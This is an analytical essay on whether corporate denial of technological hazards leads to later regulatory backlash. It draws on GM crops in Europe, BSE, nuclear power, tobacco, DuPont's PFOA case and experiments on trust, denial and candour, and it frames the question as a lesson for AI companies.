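# Does industry denial of technological risk provoke later regulatory backlash?

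## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

A company that sells a new technology often knows more about its hazards than outsiders do, and has a financial stake in what the public believes about them. Many companies have told the public there was little to worry about, and regulators have sometimes repeated the reassurance. A common view is that this backfires, because people stop believing the company and governments then restrict the technology more harshly than its dangers warrant. The usual examples are genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, civil nuclear power and cigarettes.

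People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up this view as a warning. *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that politicians who dismiss worries about a technology may lose credibility, and that public backlash tends to bring corrective measures. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, compares AI companies to tobacco companies, and Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, says they should learn from the nuclear industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, is more careful. It uses tobacco and oil as cautionary cases, but adds that AI companies' motives may differ and that many of these companies have already published safety frameworks.

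The claim has four steps. A firm or its regulator dismisses a hazard. Later an accident, a study or a leaked memo contradicts the dismissal. People then trust the firm less. That loss of trust leads governments to restrict the technology more than they would have because of the harm alone. The sequence can fail at any step. For example, the dismissal may be correct, or it may be wrong but never exposed, or exposed and ignored. The last step is the hardest to test because governments restrict dangerous things anyway. To show that denial had any effect, researchers would have to show that the same harm would have brought a milder response if the firm had admitted the risk from the start.

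### Denial, concealment, disagreement and candour

Denial here means publicly rejecting or dismissing a hazard, whether or not the speaker knows the hazard is real. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, published a booklet that played down climate risk. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford engineer had told the institute's task force six months earlier that climate change could halt world economic growth.

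Concealment means withholding evidence that one has of a hazard. The Petroleum Institute denied and concealed at the same time, which is one reason people confuse the two, but a firm can conceal a hazard without denying anything. DuPont used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, use internal papers to reconstruct how the company learned in 1984 that PFOA had entered the water supplies of nearby communities, and how its executives then chose to continue without reducing the pollution and doubled production. When a company stays silent like this, the public has no claim to disbelieve until somebody finds the papers.

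Honest disagreement is a sincere dispute about whether a hazard exists or how large it is, with the evidence open to both sides. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the argument over two particle accelerators, at Brookhaven on Long Island and at CERN near Geneva. A few experts thought the chance of collisions destroying the Earth deserved a serious assessment. Others called such a disaster implausible or impossible. Both accelerators went on to run, and no such disaster occurred.

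The physicists who said "impossible" had publicly rejected a hazard, so they had denied it under the definition above. Denial and disagreement can therefore overlap. If a historian classifies a dismissal as disagreement when events prove it right and as denial when they don't, denial will always precede trouble simply because of how the cases were classified. Historians therefore have to classify dismissals by what people said and could have known at the time.

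Unclear motives also make the sorting harder. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it had stopped a large cyberattack run mostly by AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people were using dubious studies to scare legislators because they wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). LeCun thought the warning threatened open-source models, which Meta released. An outsider can't tell how much of his objection, or of Anthropic's warning, came from scientific judgment and how much from self-interest.

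Candour means stating known hazards and uncertainties publicly before being forced to. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes an example from the mid-1970s, when the biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues published an open letter asking for a voluntary halt to research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until someone had assessed the risks. A firm can also stay silent, which is neither denial nor candour. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that airlines found it worse to name a fear about themselves than to keep quiet. If she is right, silence might serve a firm better than either denial or candour, and a study that compared only those two would miss this.

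### Distrust, regulation and backlash

Writers on the subject often treat three outcomes as one. Loss of trust is a fall in the share of people who believe a company or regulator is honest or competent about a risk. Proportionate regulation is rules that the harm would justify regardless of what anyone said about it. Backlash is restriction or public rejection beyond what the evidence of harm alone would have produced.

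Public distrust does not always lead to regulation, and regulation is not always excessive. In the spring of 2025, according to Brookings, 72 per cent of American adults in one survey had concerns about AI, while Congress was considering a ten-year halt to state AI regulation. Concern is not quite distrust, but opinion and law were clearly heading in different directions. The American seat belt requirement shows little sign of excess, and it would be odd to call it a backlash. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the requirement took nearly a decade of debate and had to overcome industry opposition. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that belts have since saved over 8,900 lives a year.

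Nuclear power is the better candidate. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected radiation deaths from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 at zero, and those from Chernobyl at about 4,000, in addition to some 35 people who died soon after the accident. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Judged by deaths alone, the fear of nuclear power looks far out of proportion. But according to the same article, a few decades with few deaths can't prove that the risk of a rare catastrophe is under control, and strict rules partly explain the low count. Some of what looks like backlash may therefore be precaution, which means restricting a technology because its harms are uncertain, before anyone has shown them.

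Identifying backlash means comparing a government's response with what it would have done about the same harm without industry denial, which nobody can observe. Two rough substitutes are practical: how that government treats another hazard of similar size, or how a different government treats the same hazard.

### How denial could lead to restriction

In the most familiar route from denial to backlash, people learn that a firm misled them and then discount whatever it says next, even when it is true. This distrust lasts longer if trust is easier to lose than to gain, a hypothesis known as trust asymmetry. Experimenters can test this part of the claim by varying what a firm says about a hazard while keeping the hazard the same.

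A regulator that repeats an industry's reassurances can lose credibility when the industry does. Nobody is then trusted to call the next product safe, and politicians may ban it because no one would believe a more nuanced judgment. Clear examples are scarce. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a newsletter essay, describes how American risk regulation had lost much of its perceived legitimacy by the early 1980s, when industry and public interest groups were both suing and scientific advisers disagreed publicly. But that loss seems to have come more from inconsistency than from denial, and it was followed by a National Academy of Sciences study of how agencies should assess risk rather than by a ban.

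Denial can also lead to backlash through the courts. A memo showing that executives knew of a hazard turns a claim about injury into a claim about deceit. DuPont insiders had called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", and the phrase became public because litigation forced the release of the papers. Judges and state attorneys can act on such a memo even if public opinion of the company hasn't changed.

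Denial could also delay regulation until it is harder to impose. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British historian of science David Collingridge, is that rules are easy to impose while a technology is young, but nobody yet knows which rules it needs. By the time the harms are clear, too many people depend on the technology and defend it. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* makes a related argument about AI, that delay invites badly designed "knee-jerk regulation". The timing argument is weak where it assumes that early rules would have been good. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 there was a high risk that AI legislation would create pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. He favoured disclosure rules at the time and now wants binding ones.

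The courtroom and timing routes can both operate without the public losing trust in anybody, so a survey showing that trust held up would not rule out either one. Researchers who found in an experiment that trust collapses would still need other evidence that restriction follows.

### Denial may simply pay

The opposite hypothesis is that denial mostly gains an industry time, which is worth more to it than the eventual penalty. *Regulation Works* (2026), an essay on the history of such fights, counts forty years between the clear scientific finding on smoking and a partial legal resolution. In the 1998 settlement, the four largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay $206 billion over twenty-five years. The industry survived and moved into new markets.

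Shapira and Zingales put numbers on the idea. A simplified version of their reasoning is that a firm does better by polluting whenever

p × S ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ < C

where p is the chance that someone catches and punishes the firm, S is the penalty, t is the number of years before it pays, r is the yearly discount rate and C is what a clean-up would cost today. DuPont began paying significant sanctions thirty-three years after the 1984 decision. Over that stretch a billion dollars shrinks to the equivalent of $100 million, which implies a discount rate of about 7 per cent. They calculate that even executives who foresaw a billion-dollar sanction could have found it worthwhile to pollute without abatement if they put the chance of punishment below 19 per cent.

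Denial and concealment lower p and raise t. The backlash claim is that they also raise S. Both can be true, so the question is whether S rises enough to outweigh the changes in p and t. With a delay like DuPont's, discovered deceit would have to multiply the penalty about tenfold to leave the firm worse off, and by more than that once we allow for the chance that nobody ever finds out. Bommasani and colleagues describe the tobacco companies' costs as severe and their reputational damage as irreversible. That may well be right, but the companies could still have come out ahead.

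One chemical is weak evidence for a general rule, and the circumstances of PFOA favoured delay. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation disciplines companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. Tests of the claim should therefore produce different results for a reactor accident and for slow contamination of drinking water. The consequences may also fall on people other than those who made the decision. By the time news of PFOA surfaced, the people who had made the 1984 decision were dead, retired or unscathed.

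### Rival causes

The obvious rival explanation is that harm itself provokes the backlash. American drug law before 1962 let a company sell a medicine without proving that it worked, and the thalidomide disaster ended that. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) attributes the change to a catastrophe so visible that doing nothing became more politically damaging than regulating, an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone having lied.

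Accidents can have larger effects than their death tolls would suggest. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible accident or exposure that puts a hazard on the agenda. An article at Just Security, a law and policy site, blames the nuclear industry's troubles on the backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster?* (2025) adds the example of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, which led Congress to create a new safety agency. In the car example, the focusing event is hard to separate from industry misconduct, because Nader exposed the industry's disregard for safety.

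Cost is easy to overlook because, in a list of outcomes, a country that stops ordering reactors when they become too expensive looks much like one that has turned against them. Prior distrust also matters, since people who already disbelieve a government for unrelated reasons will disbelieve its reassurances about a new crop, however it phrases them. A third factor is organised opposition. Bioneers' *The Illusion of Control* gives a campaigner's account of building public scepticism about GM food by working across sectors and promoting organic farming as an alternative. Campaigners have reason to overrate their campaigns, but it is plausible that such work increases scepticism, and an industry's denials make good campaign material.

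These causes also influence whether firms deny a risk. The worse a hazard is, the more a firm gains by denying it and the more reason a government has to restrict it. Denial and restriction would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

### Selection on the outcome

Most of the histories in this debate are famous because they ended badly for somebody. Choosing cases that way is called selection on the outcome, and *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows how it can mislead. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all of them tightly controlled labour, and concluded that repression helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted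 for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. In the full sample the figure was 7 per cent, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries, which the scholars had not examined, had repressed labour just as often.

For denial and backlash, the full comparison has four cells. This is what each would have to contain for the claim to hold:

| | Backlash followed | No backlash followed |
|---|---|---|
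| **Firm or regulator denied the hazard** | A larger share of its row than in the row below, at similar levels of real harm | Mainly denials that proved correct, or that nobody has exposed |
| **Firm or regulator did not deny it** | A smaller share of its row, with an accident, cost or organised opposition to account for it | Serious hazards, openly admitted, that drew proportionate rules or none |

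The popular argument draws almost entirely on cases where industry denied a risk and a backlash followed. Finding denial in nine of ten famous backlashes would not show that denial provokes backlash if companies deny hazards nine times in ten anyway (the numbers are invented). AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* asserts that all industries have followed the playbook of calling for more research, with great success for their executives. If that is even roughly right, denial can't explain why some technologies met a backlash and others didn't.

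The claim is most vulnerable in the bottom row, which does include some restrictions. The biologists were candid, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, still passed an ordinance with requirements beyond the federal ones. Anthropic, which advertises the dangers of its own products, faced export controls in 2026. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes two critics who called this an arbitrary use of export-control authority. Whether either case counts as backlash again depends on how backlash is measured.

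*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, holds that researchers should worry about this bias even if they only want to explain a single case, such as Europe and GM crops, and not to find a general law. If denial mattered in Europe, then events there would have gone differently without it, and the evidence for that has to come from places where there was less denial or less backlash.

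Filling the top right cell is harder than what Geddes had to do. She could look up slow-growing countries in World Bank tables, but there is no register of hazards that companies hid successfully. Shapira and Zingales found that it took several unlikely events together to hold DuPont to account. Luckier companies are missing from the record, so a count of known cases will probably make denial look riskier for companies than it is.

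## Do experiments show that denial costs trust and candour keeps it?

Psychologists test whether dismissing a risk leads to distrust by writing a short story about a company or a person, changing only what the speaker says or when, and asking readers how far they trust the speaker. The results partly support the claim that denial reduces trust and candour preserves it, but in some conditions denial preserves trust better than admission does.

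### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, gave trust asymmetry its name. He and his colleagues showed 103 people 45 invented pieces of news about a nuclear plant, such as good or poor record-keeping, and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Slovic reported only the share of people who gave the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the data using all the answers. On a scale of seven points in each direction, the average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 and the average good item raised it by 3.07, a large difference by the usual standards of psychology (partial eta squared of .45).

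The individual items bear more closely on denial than the averages do. Falsified records damaged trust the most, and a cover-up and an official's lie to the government were also among the most damaging items. A serious accident that the staff brought under control was among the least damaging. Trust rose most when a local board had the authority to close the plant, and comparatively little when no evidence was found that managers had withheld information. People seem to take honesty for granted, so a company loses much more trust by being dishonest than it gains by being honest. If that is right, candour mostly protects a company from losing trust, and we shouldn't expect it to win many people over.

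Slovic's participants were judging an industry that many people already disliked, and other studies suggest that prior attitudes affect how people respond to news. White and Eiser wrote twelve events, half good and half bad, and set them in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had more effect for the nuclear industry, but good news had more effect for pharmaceuticals, which people viewed less negatively. White and other colleagues found a similar contrast between food colourings and vitamins. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, which found that people's initial trust mattered as well as the type of news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about GM food and again found that bad events had the greater impact. But GM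 food was unpopular in Britain, so their result could reflect either a general tendency for bad news to have more effect or people's existing dislike of GM food.

Trust asymmetry therefore does not hold in every case. People discount news that contradicts their beliefs, so a well-liked industry has some protection from bad news and a distrusted one has very little. The same denial, exposed in the same way, could reduce trust in one industry much more than in another.

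Eiser and White also report a difference between single events and standing policies. In a small follow-up study on nuclear managers, which used a scale from −3 to +3, a good policy raised trust by 1.69 and a bad policy lowered it by 1.68. A good event raised trust by only 0.83, while a bad event lowered it by 1.55, so the asymmetry appeared only for single events. By this logic, a permanent rule that a firm must publish its safety data should do more for trust than one frank press release, though they did not compare the two.

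### Denying an accusation

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested what happens when somebody answers an accusation, which the evidence above does not show. Business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a filmed interview, performed by actors, with one candidate. The recruiter mentioned a rumour from the candidate's last job that she had filed a return understating a client's capital gains. Some viewers heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

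In the first study, 200 students rated her without learning whether she was guilty. In the second, another 444 watched the video and then read a memo reporting that the state accountancy board had either found her guilty or cleared her. The table gives their average ratings out of seven.

| Accusation | What emerged later | Integrity, if she apologised | Integrity, if she denied | Willingness to hire, if she apologised | Willingness to hire, if she denied |
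|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Nothing | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Didn't know the rules | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Didn't know the rules | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Did it on purpose | Nothing | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Did it on purpose | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Did it on purpose | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When the fault was ignorance, apologising was the better choice even if no further evidence emerged. If the board then found her guilty, her integrity score was about two points lower when she had denied the fault than when she had apologised. Viewers then gave her 2.62 after denying an honest mistake, practically the same as the 2.63 they gave her for admitting deliberate fraud. This is the closest these experiments come to the popular story in which a company turns an accident into a scandal by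 lying about it.

When the accusation was deliberate fraud, the pattern reversed, because an apology confirmed the fraud while a denial left room for doubt. Kim and colleagues argue that people don't take one failure as strong evidence of incompetence, since anyone can make a mistake. But most people assume that only a dishonest person commits fraud, so they take one admitted fraud as proof of dishonesty. Even after the board had exposed the lie, the candidate who had denied fraud scored no lower for integrity than the one who had confessed, which Kim and colleagues call an irrational reward for false denial.

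The reward looks smaller when measured by willingness to hire. Viewers thought equally badly of the exposed liar and the confessed cheat, but they were much less willing to hire the liar (2.82 against 4.07). Hiring is the closest the study comes to a decision with consequences, so it deserves more weight than ratings of character when the question is what governments do.

The same column allows a rough calculation of when a guilty person should deny fraud. Denial gained her 0.88 points if nothing emerged and lost her 1.25 if the board found her guilty, so the two balance when the chance of exposure is

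0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 1.25) ≈ 41 per cent.

Below that, denial was the better choice. The figures come from two different groups of students and don't show the odds for any real company. But the reasoning matches Shapira and Zingales's analysis of DuPont.

Rejecting an accusation about past conduct also differs somewhat from dismissing a hazard, because a chemical company that calls its product safe may simply be wrong. If only harm emerges later, people can attribute the statement to incompetence, whereas papers like DuPont's call the company's honesty into question. A company whose product is safe also has good reason to say so. In the fraud condition, the innocent candidate scored 5.30 for integrity when she denied the charge and 3.39 when she apologised.

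### Companies under suspicion

People might be less forgiving of a corporation than of a job applicant. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) reports an experiment in which 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read mock newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented energy company suspected of bribing foreign officials. In one version of the first article the allegations were unproven, and in the other a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official taking money from a Renergi executive. A second article, dated two days later, reported that the company had either apologised or called the allegations groundless.

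The apology did no better than the denial even when there was footage, although Fuoli and colleagues had expected it to. With weak evidence, readers rated Renergi's integrity at 3.59 out of seven after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. With strong evidence, the scores were 3.16 and 2.43. The footage did remove the denial's advantage in the company's perceived ability and readers' willingness to rely on it, but the apology did not come out ahead on either measure.

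The most likely reason is that the evidence was strong but not conclusive. Readers rated it 4.84 out of seven, whereas Kim and colleagues had supplied an official ruling. Denial seems to work as long as some doubt remains, so an industry that can keep the science looking unsettled may benefit from denial for a long time. Fuoli and colleagues stress that they measured only the immediate reaction and that openness may still be beneficial later. They add that Swedes' high trust in the courts may have made their readers lenient.

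In earlier experiments on corporate crises, apology had mostly worked best. But many of those experiments used plane crashes and product recalls, where nobody suspected the company of causing harm on purpose, so the results fit the distinction between failures of competence and failures of honesty fairly well. Some of the apologies also came with an offer to pay the victims' bills.

There is also some evidence from real firms. In ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021), a researcher describes how their team classified companies' responses to crises as apologies, excuses or denials, then tracked media coverage over the next seven days. An apology could make things worse because, as Kim and colleagues also argue, it admits guilt. However, these firms chose their own responses. Companies may apologise mainly when the case against them is already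 overwhelming, and coverage would be bad whatever they said.

### Telling the bad news first

Candour, unlike an apology, comes before anyone else has made an accusation. Lawyers and psychologists have long studied one form of it, called "stealing thunder", which means revealing your own wrongdoing before a third party does. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, pooled all six of their experiments, including some that had given unclear results separately. The 1,573 participants were students in Canada and Spain. They read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had neglected a patient, and learned of the wrongdoing either from the man himself or from someone else.

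Confessing first helped only a little. It had a correlation of .13 with trustworthiness, .09 with credibility and .08 with expertise, so who broke the news accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in trust. In the main experiment, with 201 students, the politician's trustworthiness rose from 3.76 to 4.75 on a nine-point scale when he confessed first, and to about 5.7 when he also explained why he was coming forward or how his team had found the problem.

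The politician in the comparison group kept quiet, so the experiments compare candour with silence, not with denial. The gap between candour and an exposed denial might be wider.

Studies of companies also suggest that candour protects trust, though not in every case. In *Softening the blow* (2013), consumers judged a firm less harshly when it had disclosed its own bad news, because they found it more trustworthy. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018) tested 273 Dutch participants and found that early disclosure worked better than waiting when a product had caused harm, but reported no such advantage when the crisis was a moral one. Firms that already had a good reputation also ended up with more trust after disclosing than firms with a bad one, so, as with Slovic's asymmetry, the firms that most needed the benefit got less of it.

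*Weathering the crisis* (2016) adds a further condition, finding that early disclosure was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Outside a laboratory, a company's critics will usually point out that intent.

### Admitting hazards before anyone is hurt

Most of these studies concern something that has already gone wrong. Fewer experiments deal with hazards that may or may not materialise, which are the subject of the backlash claim. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses in an experimental design and found that open communication about risks at work was important for building trust in the people who managed those risks. But nurses have to deal with these hazards anyway, whereas customers and voters can refuse a technology.

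The largest test came during the pandemic, when Petersen, Bor and colleagues ran preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes (*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, 2021). Some participants read vague reassurance about a vaccine, and others read specific information that was either favourable or unfavourable. Disclosing the drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it left people with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

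This result complicates the advice to be candid. A health authority may accept lower uptake today in order to be believed next year, but a company that sells only one product might not. Still, people who turn down a product because they understand its drawbacks are responding to the hazard itself, which is not backlash. Candour could therefore reduce both backlash and sales, and a firm that looked only at its sales would conclude that candour had failed.

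Experiments on food marketing show a milder version of the same gap. *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* reports that when a brand volunteered a drawback of one product, people trusted another of its products more than they did after ordinary self-promotion. The gain in their intention to buy was less reliable and disappeared after a correction for multiple comparisons. The effect on trust in the brand also weakened when the drawback came as a surprise, so a firm that discloses an unsuspected hazard may gain less trust.

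Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly in five experiments with 5,780 people, though officials often worry that it will damage their credibility. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell mostly when it was expressed in words. A numerical range did little or no harm. The experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website, covered topics including immigration and global warming, so people may react less calmly to a range around the chance of a reactor accident.

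Announcing precautions may be riskier than stating uncertainty. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, told people about measures to limit exposure to the electromagnetic fields of mobile phone technology. The measures were meant to reassure people, but could make them more worried and lower their trust in the protection of public health. Presumably people took the precautions as a sign of danger. A firm may conclude from this result that it should keep its precautions quiet, but that would be concealment if the precautions rest on evidence of a real hazard.

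### From minutes to decades

In most of these experiments, participants read a text or watched a video and filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards. An industry's denial goes on for years and comes from many speakers, while opponents answer it. Every participant also reads the verdict within minutes, whereas the verdict on DuPont took decades and many people never heard about the case. Because the experimenters choose whether and when guilt emerges, they can measure the effect of exposure but not how often it happens.

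Familiarity could also change the results. Kim and colleagues studied a first meeting. They cite an earlier experiment on cooperation in which admitting fault worked better after a short acquaintance, but denial could work better after a longer one. Most companies that face accusations have dealt with the public for a long time.

Experiments that measure only trust in imaginary companies also leave out the legal risk of confessing. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of firms that disclose their own legal violations, describes a familiar conflict between crisis teams, who want quick and full disclosure, and lawyers, who fear the consequences of what a spokesperson says. A confession that improves trust slightly may also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to win.

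Surveys that follow opinion over a longer time suggest that trust and attitudes are less fragile than Slovic feared. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and surveyed them again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away and to new ones anywhere in the country. But the shift was modest, and people's views before the accident strongly predicted their views after it. British trust in the people who managed the risks of biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad news. The asymmetry hypothesis implies that this trust should have stayed low for years, but *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* reports from the Eurobarometer surveys that it increased sharply by 2002.

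Neither survey isolates the effect of denial. The experiments that do isolate it measure outcomes such as ratings of character, willingness to hire or buy, and acceptance of a vaccine, but not support for a ban or a licensing rule. Even a short-lived effect of denial on trust could have lasting consequences, because a restriction passed while trust is low can stay in force long after trust has recovered.

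## Did reassurance from companies and officials turn Europe against GM crops?

The European Union (EU) approved its first GM crop import in April 1996. By June 1999 several governments were blocking all new approvals, and in 2001 the EU adopted strict rules under which farmers still grow almost no GM crops. A popular explanation is that Monsanto and complacent officials provoked a backlash by playing down the risks. Two facts make the case a good test of that claim. Nobody has shown that eating an approved GM food made people ill, so harm alone can't account for the rules. Monsanto also sold the same seeds in the United States, with much the same assurances, without a comparable backlash.

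### From unlabelled soya to a moratorium

The crop approved in 1996 was Roundup Ready soya, which Monsanto, an American agrochemical company, had modified to survive its weedkiller glyphosate. The first shipments reached Europe that November. Traders had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and soya derivatives go into many processed foods, so most shoppers were about to eat a GM ingredient with no way of knowing it. Greenpeace launched a Europe-wide campaign as the ships arrived. The French newspaper *Libération* warned its readers of "mad soya", alluding to mad cow disease in British cattle, which had become a scandal that spring.

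British shoppers had already accepted a GM food. Two supermarket chains sold a clearly labelled paste made from a GM tomato, which the British firm Zeneca had developed. It sold well, according to Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001), in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*, the final report of an EU-funded project known as PABE. But the paste was also cheaper than its rivals, and anyone who disliked the idea could choose not to buy it, so comparing it with the soya is not a clean test of candour against concealment. Despite the label, supermarkets removed the paste along with other GM products in 1999.

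Governments added to the confusion. In June 1996 France was the only member state willing to vote for Bt176, a pest-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decided to authorise it anyway that December. By March 1997 Austria, Luxembourg and Italy had banned it, though Italy soon lifted its ban, and France had refused to let its farmers grow it. A new French government allowed cultivation in November 1997, the country's highest administrative court suspended the permission the following September, and by June 1999 France was calling for a halt to all approvals. Marris and colleagues think these reversals did more to start the French controversy than campaigners or opinion polls. Changing policy this often isn't the same as denying a hazard, but it gives people reason to doubt that anybody is in control of it.

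From May 1997 an EU regulation required labels on new GM foods, but it did not cover the GM soya and maize already on the market until that November, a year after the first shipments arrived. Even then, the rules exempted ingredients such as refined oil, in which laboratories could find no modified DNA or protein.

In the summer of 1998 Monsanto ran a large advertising campaign, mainly in British and French newspapers. The advertisements promoted GM crops but also printed contact details for critics such as Greenpeace. Britain's advertising regulator later upheld several complaints about misleading claims. The campaign failed, and an internal Monsanto poll that leaked in November described a collapse in British support. By then Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at a Scottish research institute, had said on television that his animal tests on GM potatoes pointed to possible harm. The Royal Society,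 Britain's national academy of science, later judged the work flawed, but newspapers covered the story for months. By mid-July 1999, after a flood of calls from customers, three big British supermarket chains had withdrawn every product with GM ingredients, and most of the others followed.

On 25 June 1999, France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend new authorisations. This was called the "de facto moratorium" because no law imposed it. The EU had approved nothing since April 1998. That halt began before Monsanto's advertisements, Pusztai's broadcast and the British press campaign, so they can't have started it, contrary to the popular story. They may have turned it into a policy.

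Robert Shapiro, Monsanto's chief executive, addressed a Greenpeace conference in London by video link that October. He conceded that people had understandably taken the company's confidence for arrogance and that "too often we forgot to listen", but not that the crops were dangerous.

The EU still tightened its rules. Directive 2001/18, adopted in March 2001, limited approvals to ten years and made companies monitor their crops after release. Two 2003 regulations extended labelling to refined ingredients and set a threshold of 0.9 per cent for accidental GM content. The moratorium ended in 2004, when the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation without proving a hazard, and most have done so.

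### What officials had said about beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease that British vets identified in cattle in 1986. In February 1989 a committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood advised the government that the risk to people was remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassurance and mostly left out the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras, and for years officials told the public that British beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of a new brain disease in ten young people. That disease has killed about 180 people in Britain.

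A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied. They had believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent a panic. Phillips still called their campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. The ministers' denial was therefore sincere, but events thoroughly disproved it. The EU approved the American soya two weeks after the announcement.

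The timing makes it plausible that people carried their distrust over from beef to soya. PABE gives the most direct evidence on whether they did. Between 1998 and 2000 the researchers held 55 focus groups, eleven each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and recruited people they expected to disagree. Most participants were neither for nor against GM crops. They saw both advantages and drawbacks, and knew they understood little of the science.

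Marris and colleagues report that participants in their study took it for granted that science can't foresee every effect of a new technology. They did not demand zero risk, although many officials and executives thought the public did. They distrusted institutions that denied the uncertainty. One complaint about earlier affairs began "They kept assuring us that there was no risk". Participants described the BSE affair as normal official behaviour, whereas many policymakers blamed it for a sudden loss of faith in regulators. Participants grouped BSE with pesticides, dioxins in animal feed and nuclear technology, and expected officials to behave the same way over GM food.

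Participants thought the risks of medicines were handled better than those of GM food. Pills come with a leaflet that lists side effects and asks patients to report new ones, which participants saw as a sign that somebody was taking uncertainty seriously. GM food came with a blanket statement that there was no evidence of risk. Participants also thought companies were entitled to seek profit, within rules, but they resented advertising that presented Monsanto and its competitors as humanitarians feeding the poor.

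Companies might not have sold more soya by being franker. Once the groups accepted that the long-term effects were uncertain, they asked why anyone needed the product. "What is the urgency for this life-scale experiment?" one participant asked. The soya helped American farmers control weeds, so companies had no good answer for European shoppers. In the vaccine experiments by Petersen, Bor and colleagues, admitting drawbacks raised trust but lowered uptake, and honesty about GM food might well have done the same.

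Focus groups can show how people reason but not how many think a certain way. The first groups met when the French controversy was already well under way, so participants may have picked up ready-made explanations for a dislike that had other causes. The team also worried that its shared interview plan had made the five countries look more alike than they were, but eventually rejected that explanation.

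The similarity between countries is a larger problem for the backlash claim. People in Spain, where there was hardly any public controversy, used the same arguments as people in Britain and France, where there was a great deal. Spanish farmers were growing GM maize commercially throughout. In Britain, the arguments in autumn 1999 were much the same as in January, before the newspapers took up the subject. If distrust was about equal everywhere, it can't explain why only some countries restricted GM crops.

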